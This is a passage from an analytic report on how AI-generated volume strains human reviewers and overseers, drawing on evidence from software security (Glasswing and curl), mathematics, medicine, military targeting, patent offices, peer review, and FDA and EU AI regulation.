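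Evidence from workplaces covers many more people but is harder to interpret. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) analyzed data on more than 10,000 developers and was published by a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, and the average change was 154% larger, but review times were 91% longer. The figure for review time doesn't separate time spent reading a change from time spent waiting for a reviewer, so either could explain the increase.

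Bugs per developer rose by 9% in the same data. Since the number of changes nearly doubled, bugs per change appear to have fallen by almost half, unless many were still undiscovered. Nobody assigned teams to use AI, so other differences between the teams could explain any of these figures.

Checking takes more effort when the person doing it has to answer for the result. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company whose software supports public health and tax services. All ten software engineers in the group expressed anxiety about being accountable for AI-written code, and seven reported a heavier mental load. One checked the AI's work line by line because he was accountable for it. Another said that without this responsibility the work "would be a lot faster". A third found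 his work easier with AI but worried more about doing something wrong.

Only one of the 11 people in other roles described a heavier mental load. None of the three testers did, perhaps because they were already used to checking other people's work. Several engineers regularly wrote code by hand to keep up their skills. Alami and colleagues suggest this may also preserve their ability to check the AI's code.

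The interviewees were volunteers from a single company, and the researchers did not measure how long reviews took. The company was also encouraging staff to reach higher levels of AI use, which some found stressful in itself. The study therefore helps explain why checking feels demanding, but can't show how much work AI added.

### Security flaws found faster than people can check them

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, shows the same imbalance on a much larger scale. The table gives the running totals from its published dashboard as of November 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

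| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Those maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

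Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in *Infosecurity Magazine*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes. Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws marked 217 as fixed and listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The German technology site KIberblick explains the discrepancy in *Glasswing* (2026). The dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed". Even on the higher count, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws.

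Between September 8 and November 2, the number of possible flaws rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The comparison is harsh because most of the new findings had not yet reached maintainers, and those that had were often too recent to have led to a fix. VulnCheck also sells its own vulnerability data. But VulnCheck is right that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the same flaw. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same period, and someone had to recognize each one as a duplicate.

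Companies with large security teams seem to be coping better. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. The results were much worse at curl. Of the 34 reports that curl had published from Anthropic's email, the project confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. The six confirmed vulnerabilities were 24% of the 25 reports it had assessed.

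The two rates measure different things. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings when choosing what the firms review, whereas curl received unreviewed findings that the AI had mostly rated low in severity. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that users can't normally reach.

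Each report to curl came with a reproducer, a short demonstration that triggers the fault. The maintainers don't have to search for the fault, but they still have to judge whether an attacker could exploit it and how serious it is. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### The limits that curl imposed

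In his weekly update of October 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had received about ten new reports a day for several days. He spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. If each report took just four hours to assess, one day's reports would take one person a full 40-hour working week.

Ignoring the reports would be dangerous because some describe real flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project was bringing forward a release to fix 22 flaws. Curl rated one of them high severity, which it had done for only two other flaws since 2021.

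The project has instead made reports easier to handle. As Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), people must now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, which lets more people help assess and fix them. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell into these two categories. The project still handles serious flaws in private because attackers can also read public reports.

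The project also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. According to Stenberg, some people were submitting long AI-generated explanations of changes they didn't seem to understand. curl now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words and pays no rewards for finding vulnerabilities.

These measures return some of the work to the people who submit reports, who can also do more checking before they submit. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search that double-checks each flaw and attaches evidence before reporting it. By the site's own account, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, a tiny sample compared with Anthropic's. Still, extra checking by one finder could spare many maintainers from repeating the work.

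From January 2027, maintainers will have less time to respond to flaws Anthropic reports. Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days and other flaws after 45, instead of 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a flaw one AI can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret for months no longer protects users. Anthropic acknowledges that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

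### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can do much more of the checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Readers can infer little about the rest from three withdrawals in one day, since nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts by then.

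The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof. Its checker starts from the definitions and axioms and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It rejects a proof with a gap or a wrong sign, however convincing it looks. A mathematician reading an ordinary manuscript has to check each line by hand, and can get tired or accept a step because it looks familiar.

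The reviewer of a machine-checked proof no longer has to verify the argument, but still has to verify that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Lean's natural numbers, for example, include no negative numbers, so any subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, and Lean will accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. A theorem that uses this kind of subtraction may mean something different from the same formula in a textbook.

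A faulty definition can also make a theorem empty. Suppose someone wants to prove that every network of a certain type has a short route between any two points, but defines the type so strictly that no network qualifies. The statement is then true because there are no such networks, and a correct proof of it establishes nothing about the networks the person had in mind.

A reviewer must also find out whether the code covers the manuscript's main result or only part of it, and whether it relies on unproved assumptions, which Lean can list automatically. The reviewer still has to answer questions that no proof checker addresses, such as whether the result is new and important.

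This still saves the reviewer a lot of work. A proof may run to thousands of lines while the theorem and its definitions fit on a page, so the reviewer can concentrate on that page. For the roughly 400 manuscripts that came without proof code, someone has to read the whole argument or translate it into Lean, though AI can help with the translation.

### Doctors who scored higher but took longer

A treatment plan has no equivalent of a proof checker. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient with a 2-centimeter lung nodule. Although the nodule could well be cancer, the right plan depends on the patient and could be an immediate biopsy, a later one, a special scan or repeated scans over time. Someone who is unlikely to return for an appointment may need the biopsy at once, while someone with a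 short life expectancy may be better off without it.

In one trial, 92 American doctors had an hour to work through up to five written cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43.0% | 35.7% | 6.5 points |
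| Average time per case | 801.5 seconds | 690.2 seconds | 119.3 seconds |

Overall, the doctors lost time, though the uncertainty range for the extra time runs from 17 seconds to almost four minutes. If doctors took two extra minutes over each patient, a morning clinic with 20 patients would last 40 minutes longer. Whether the better decisions are worth the extra time depends on how else the doctors would use it.

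Thinking for longer explains little of the improvement. Each extra minute was associated with a score only 0.6 points higher, and doctors with GPT-4 still scored 5.4 points higher after adjusting for time. Adjusting for answer length reduced the gain to 3.7 points, so some of it may have come from writing more.

The trial did not record how much of the extra time doctors spent checking GPT-4's output rather than typing questions and reading replies. The scoring also gave doctors little reason to check, because wrong answers lost no points. A doctor who copied a harmful suggestion alongside a good one would have scored as well as one who left it out. In a separate assessment, about 8% of answers in each group could have led to severe harm, so there was no sign that GPT-4 had made the doctors' plans more dangerous.

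GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, slightly more than the doctors who used it. The doctors' judgment therefore made no measurable difference to the score, although the estimate for GPT-4 alone is imprecise because it comes from only 25 answers. Checking may still be useful, since removing a wrong suggestion would not have raised the score.

AI doesn't always make doctors slower. The doctors who used AMIE to revise their lists of diagnoses took no longer than those who used search engines. Deciding whether a disease belongs on a list may be quicker than deciding whether a whole treatment plan suits a patient, but the two trials also used different AI systems and cases.

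### Replacing judgment with a test

The earlier example of the programmer shows how much time a reliable automatic test can save. Suppose only 10% of the AI's versions are usable and it writes up to 20, which gives an 88% chance that at least one is usable. A programmer who checks them one by one until a usable version appears loses 79 minutes on average compared with writing the change by hand. If an automatic test first rejects every unusable version, the programmer checks only one version that passed and saves about 40 minutes.

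Extra candidates therefore create much less work for people when a reliable automatic test exists than when a person's judgment is the only test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic concentrated its early searches for security flaws on memory corruption, where a program writes to or reads from the wrong part of the computer's memory, because monitoring software can confirm such faults objectively.

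An imperfect test can still be useful. If it passes every usable version and 10% of the unusable ones, 53% of the versions that pass are usable, well above the programmer's break-even share of 25%. Most software tests are imperfect in this way, because they cover only the behavior that someone thought to test. A change that passes them all can still be hard to maintain, or it can do something the customer didn't want.

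Where no such test exists, an AI system could act as the judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun with three newer models, two of which scored close to chance and one below it.

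A model guessing at random on only 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so these results don't clearly separate the models from one another or from guessing. The humans scored 77%, which also shows that people who know the field often disagree about which proposal is better. But the newer models show no sign of the rapid improvement AI has made in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm answers.

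A weak judge barely reduces the work of checking. Suppose an AI judge assessed the programmer's versions one at a time and was right about 60% of the usable ones and 60% of the unusable ones. Only 14% of the versions it approved would be usable, compared with 10% of all versions, so the programmer would still lose time by checking them. If the judge were right 77% of the time, the share would rise to 27%, just above the break-even point.

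## Review capacity, waiting time and seconds per decision

Many overseers can't cut their workload by asking an AI for fewer versions, as a programmer can, because other people decide how many items they receive. Patent examiners, for example, must handle every application filed. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If November was a normal month and the office could process 10% more applications than that each month, it would need about 16 more months to clear the applications left over from December.

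### How waiting time grows near capacity

Queues also form without any surge. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ items an hour and λ items arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the decision on it is

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

The table applies this to a reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of items waiting or under review |
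|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The review itself takes six minutes on average, and the rest is waiting. Items wait even when the reviewer has spare time overall, because several may arrive together or one may take half an hour to review. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to catch up afterwards. At exactly 10 arrivals an hour there is none, because the reviewer can't make up time spent idle when the queue is empty.

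The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival and works at the same speed however long the queue is. It also assumes that items arrive at random at a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws one, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waiting would halve, and the average time including the review would fall from 60 minutes to 33 at 9 arrivals an hour. Batches, such as the 45 reports in Anthropic's email to curl, make waits longer. The averages apply once the queue has settled, which takes many shifts at 9.5 arrivals an hour, so a reviewer who starts the day with an empty queue will see shorter waits at first.

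When a reviewer is close to capacity, small changes in arrivals or reviewing speed have a large effect on the average time to a decision. For a reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour, an AI system that raises arrivals from 9 to 9.5 an hour adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the average time from one hour to two. If the reviewer then learns to handle 11 items an hour, the average falls to 40 minutes.

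### Ten minutes each or one minute each

Sometimes every item needs a decision by the end of the day, so the queue must not grow. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, enough to give 48 items ten minutes each or 480 items one minute each. Giving 480 items ten minutes each would take ten shifts. An overseer with only one shift must leave items waiting, examine each one less carefully, or examine only some of them.

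Suppose ten of the 480 items are dangerous, and a ten-minute check always catches them. Checking 48 items at random catches one dangerous item on average. Spending a minute on every item does better if a one-minute look catches more than a tenth of the dangerous ones. It probably would if the danger were a command that deletes a whole folder, but perhaps not if it were a subtle flaw in a long code change. Checking the 48 riskiest-looking items may work better still if the dangerous ones look risky.

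Naito cites a study of patent examiners that offers some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time per item. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor watches. But it is plausible that less time leads to more grants, because an examiner has to find a reason to reject an application, which takes time.

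### Longer waits for cancer diagnoses in England

Hospitals usually let the queue grow. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a trial of a new test sent more people for scans and specialist appointments. More than 142,000 volunteers in eight regions of England took part, according to the trial's website, NHS-Galleri. The yearly blood test looks for signs of many cancers at once, and anyone with a positive result needs further tests. Machine learning helps to interpret the results, but the test is not an AI system that offers a doctor options.

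Mann and colleagues compared the eight regions with the 13 that did not take part. They counted a diagnosis as delayed if a patient referred for suspected cancer waited more than 28 days for an answer. Their main analysis covered almost 1.9 million referrals for cancers of the lung, head and neck, and upper digestive tract, for which England had no routine screening.

In the participating regions, the share of delayed diagnoses rose from 28.6% in the six months before the trial to 29.6% in its first six months. Elsewhere it fell from 28.9% to 26.3%. After adjustment, the trial was associated with an increase of 3.4 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.9 to 5.0). The estimated increase was 4.8 points in the next six months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the first year. Referrals also rose more in the participating regions at first, which is consistent with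 extra patients lengthening the queue.

Most of the initial gap arose because delays fell in other regions, so the result assumes that the participating regions would have followed the same trend without the trial. They may not have, because the organizers chose the regions instead of drawing them at random, the pandemic was still disrupting hospitals, and the NHS introduced its 28-day standard just as the trial was starting. Running the trial may also have taken up staff time. The researchers found no significant increase in delays across all suspected cancers combined. The effect may have faded because hospitals added capacity or because its cause was temporary.

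Ranji bases his worry that AI could lengthen other patients' waits on this study. He points out that over 90% of people referred for suspected cancer in the UK do not have it, but all of them have to queue to find out. The parallel holds only if AI leads doctors to order more tests, and the Swiss trial of Isabel found no clear sign of that in emergency departments.

### Twenty seconds per target

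Military commanders are less able to wait, because a target may move. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel's army had allegedly used to find militants in Gaza. Fortune (2024) summarizes the claims, which came from unnamed intelligence officers, but could not verify them. By this account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets at one point had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet they spent just seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

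At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, the review would take about 770 shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed, and checking the target's sex would clear none of the men among them. More time would have helped only if the officers had also looked at the evidence behind each name.

The IDF, Israel's army, denied in a statement to the *Guardian* that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

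The two accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but less directly about the time spent on each target, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they don't show that the number of targets alone caused the short checks. According to Fortune, the officers said that the list was very long and that most people on it were of little importance. The Longreads passage adds that the army did not require them to find out why the machine had flagged a name. Under the same rules, officers might have checked names on a shorter list just as briefly.

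Other statements do suggest that targets were arriving faster than people could review them. Tech Brew reports that the army's former chief of staff said one of its AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. The Conversation quotes an intelligence officer saying that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

### Attack plans in the US Air Force's trials

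AI can also generate plans for attacking a target. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, software matched available weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

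At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours for a single problem. Human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans, according to a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and they knew those plans well by the time they finished. Someone who receives plans from a machine still has to learn what is in them.

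The two accounts differ on the quality of the AI's output. Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to over 90%. The general, Robert Claude, said that not all of the AI's plans were workable and that their mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected people to keep checking every plan for the foreseeable future. If 70% of 300 solutions were valid, 90 would be flawed, and an officer might need to know a good deal about sensors to identify them.

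Results were much better in the third experiment, which covered more complex plans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. These are initial results from the organization that ran the experiment. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, which had caused the kind of mistake Claude described, so people added its effects by hand.

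If 97% of plans are workable, a commander gains little by seeing 30 just to find one that works. The better reason for having several is that they carry different risks, or that the situation may change. Colonel John Ohlund, who helped lead the experiments, said that many plans are explored and only some carried out, which keeps options open. The software could keep options open by showing two or three plans and holding the rest until the commander needs an alternative.

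Ward reviewed research on how the amount of choice affects decisions and concluded that more options and information make people more confident but can lead to worse results. This is dangerous for a commander, who may be most confident when making the worst choice. The harm is smaller when people know the kind of decision well, and greater when the decision is difficult or complex. Ward therefore favors decision aids that adapt to the person and the task, which sometimes means offering less. His argument calls for some caution because research on choice overload has had mixed results. The Air Force compared people with AI tools but didn't test whether commanders choose better from three AI plans than from thirty.

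### The pace of strikes on Iran in 2026

American forces used a system of this kind, the Maven Smart System, on a large scale in the campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines intelligence from many sources, ranks possible targets and suggests how to strike them. After a strike, it can review the damage and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

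The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran bombing campaign, or about 340 a day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that American and Israeli forces together hit more targets per day in the first days than in any campaign of recent decades. After three weeks, the United States was still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day, according to an estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

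Reviews can be careful even in a fast campaign. Giving 340 targets an hour's scrutiny each would take about 43 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large military could provide. The published figures don't include the number of reviewers or the time they spent. The Pentagon declined to comment on how well Maven had performed. Careful review would matter because, Tech Brew reports, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in American military tests from 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system may have improved since.

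On the first day, an American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed over 170 people, most of them children. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that found intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. He writes that AI's role is unclear, and officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it whether the review took 20 seconds or an hour. Catching the mistake required a second source, such as a recent photograph, and someone with time to look for it.

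### Peer reviewers who use AI

Overloaded reviewers can also keep up by having an AI do the reviewing. Scientific conferences rely on researchers to judge each other's papers, usually unpaid and on top of their own work. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, far more than in earlier years, according to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*. About 18,000 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four each.

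Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI had written 15,899 of the reviews in full. Pangram sells the detection software behind this estimate, so it has an interest in the result. But when Pangram ran the software on reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, the software labelled none of them fully AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%.

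Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews were longer than human-written ones and gave papers a higher average score, about 4.4 compared with 4.1. Emi takes the higher scores as a sign that reviewers had left the judgment to AI as well as the writing. The scores could also be higher because reviewers who use AI are more generous in general or received better papers.

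Nobody has shown that overload caused this. Emi did not compare reviewers with two papers to reviewers with six, and some people would probably use AI to save time even with one paper to review. A rule against using AI doesn't stop everyone. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how ICML, another large conference, caught 398 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. ICML rejected all 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted themselves.

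A person still has to check a review that has been delegated to AI. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that finding out whether an AI's review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. At ICLR, that work fell to the area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend which papers to accept. The conference ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The chairs then had to judge whether the review was still good. The conference also searched papers for references to works that don't exist, and at least three people examined each paper that its software flagged. Detecting careless use of AI therefore gave some of the same scarce experts more to review.

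A third conference, AAAI, used AI openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how it added an official AI review to the human ones for its 2026 meeting. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, so the people making the decision had one more review to read for each paper.

### Limiting submissions without judging them

Naito proposes limiting how much work reaches the reviewers. The total load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose reviewers can handle twice the current load, and the load grows by 30% a year. They will reach their limit in 2.6 years, and doubling the number of reviewers would add only another 2.6 years. If the load grew by 15% a year instead, the original reviewers could keep up for five years. Slowing the growth therefore has a more lasting effect than a single round of hiring.

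Naito argues that the limit must not depend on a submission's quality, because an AI judging quality would make mistakes and a person judging it would use up the time the limit is supposed to save. His design relies on counting instead.

1. Each person, after proving their identity, may submit a certain number of items per period.
2. A program counts features such as a patent application's claims, pages and references, and divides each count by the median for past applications in the field. Any result below 1 counts as 1. The program then multiplies the results, so an application with twice the usual number of all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Offices can give some features more weight than others.
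3. Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the permitted score must spend time to get the item into the queue. In Naito's example, they wait in an office for two hours, multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. An application at eight times the threshold takes 16 hours.
4. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week between them, and carry unfinished items over to the next week.

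The fourth rule protects scrutiny because reviewers never have to rush, but it causes delay, and the backlog still grows without end if work keeps arriving faster than they can do it. The first three rules are there to prevent that. Naito uses waiting instead of a fee because a rich company could easily pay a fee, whereas nobody can copy an hour of a person's time. He offers the waiting room only to show that such a limit is possible, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

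Nobody has tried the full design. In Naito's simulation, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but he had to assume the important numbers. Most of the simulated cases lost this advantage if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years. They might learn much sooner, since a language model can already shorten a patent application to a given number of pages.

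A limit that ignores content will also hold back good work. A drug application with evidence from many clinical trials would score higher than one with evidence from a few, and patients might wait longer for the better-tested drug. Naito replies that such a submission is classified correctly because it takes longer to review. It does take longer, but the score doesn't measure what the submission is worth, so a short, worthless application would pass the limit.

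The waiting would be hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people who can't afford to miss work. Companies could hire others to wait for them. At $30 an hour, the basic waiting time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a company whose application is worth $10,000 to it and scores twice the threshold.

Naito does not intend the design for doctors who use AI to diagnose their own patients, because the number of patients already limits the number of cases. But an AI system can still lengthen the list of diagnoses for each patient, which a limit on cases does not prevent.

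He considers a plain limit on the number of submissions the most dependable part, and several organizations already have one. Curl limits each contributor to two open code changes, and in 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* limits each author to 20 papers, of which no more than one may lack an author qualified to review for the conference.

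The limit of 20 should exclude little good research. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The limit of one is more likely to exclude good research. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. Those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the program committee, but ICLR acknowledges that many were excellent. A newcomer with two excellent papers and no qualified co-author now has to hold one back. ICLR also recognizes that, under the rule, established researchers could offer to be named as co-authors on such newcomers' papers without having contributed to them.

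## What laws and guidance assume about the overseer's workload

ICLR and curl limit submissions because their reviewers have limited time. The main American and European rules on AI oversight instead specify what an overseer must be able to see, understand and overrule, and mostly let the employer decide how many items the overseer reviews. American guidance on medical software comes closest to a rule about option sets, because from 2022 its treatment of a program depended partly on whether the program gave doctors a list or a single answer.

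### A list or a single answer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors make decisions. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software through the 21st Century Cures Act. A program is exempt if it meets four criteria, simplified here.

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
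3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's rules began to address lists in September 2022, when the agency interpreted the criterion on recommendations. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), explained that a list of options met the criterion, whether or not the software ranked them. A specific diagnosis or course of treatment did not, and neither did an urgent alarm. A program that met the other criteria could therefore avoid regulation if it showed ten possible diagnoses, but not if it showed only its first choice.

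The FDA's reason was automation bias. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency thought people might rely too heavily on "a single, specific, selected output or solution", more so than on a list. The levels-of-automation scale reflects the same idea. A doctor can accept a single diagnosis without thinking of another, but has to choose when given three.

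The evidence for this is thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA cites only one source for its concern about automation bias, a 2004 aeronautics paper. That paper is about time-critical decisions, so it may be more relevant to urgency than to the number of options. In Zhang and colleagues' image-labeling experiment, ten suggestions were sometimes better than one and sometimes worse, depending largely on whether the right label was among them.

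Developers had a different objection. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports their complaint that the rule "forced developers to engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines clearly favored one option. Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022) had warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome was by far the most probable. These criticisms come from law firms with clients in the industry, but the earlier rule for when an option is worth checking supports them, since checking a very unlikely option can take more effort than its average benefit justifies.

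FDA revised the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. Software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" still fails the criterion on recommendations. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. In one of FDA's examples, a program may give several possible diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". A health professional must still review and finalize the result.

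Single-answer software still fails the criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain, but FDA has chosen not to regulate it. Cooley says the guidance allows such software to count as a non-device, which goes further than the text. The result for developers is the same for now, but FDA can reverse its choice. Danzis and Dworkin add that the guidance doesn't define how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate. A company might cite an established guideline or only its model's confidence, and confidence alone would be a poor reason to hide the alternatives.

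FDA has not set a maximum length for the list. A list of two options and a list of fifty can both meet the criterion on recommendations, although the longer list takes far more work to check. The list rule treats having a choice as protection against automation bias, which assumes that the doctor has time to choose.

### Urgent decisions and busy doctors

Software for urgent decisions fails FDA's criterion on independent review because a health professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review" the basis for a recommendation. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. FDA also recommends avoiding information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available.

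A doctor may lack time to check software's recommendations even when a decision isn't urgent. One of FDA's examples is a ranked list of cancer drugs, accompanied by full reports of the clinical studies behind it. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. If the list has six drugs with two studies each, and each study takes 15 minutes to read, checking the list takes three hours. A doctor could do that for one patient a week but not for ten a day. The software would qualify in both clinics, because FDA judges its intended use, not each doctor's schedule.

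The assumption that a professional can check the software is older than the Cures Act. Sidley describes a 1987 draft policy that exempted software if a competent person would intervene before it affected anyone's health. FDA dropped the approach after companies complained that software was becoming too complex for health professionals to fully understand.

FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed grid that rates risk by how strongly the software directs an action, or whether it acts by itself, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is not draft guidance, and formal policy could be months or years away.

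FDA also asks whether AI agents need extra oversight when they leave fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This question comes closer to addressing workload, but more opportunities don't always lead to better review. An agent that stops for approval 200 times a day offers more opportunities than one that stops five times, but the evidence on approval prompts suggests that people may examine each one less carefully.

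### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. Article 14 describes the human oversight these systems must allow, and Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organizations that use them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

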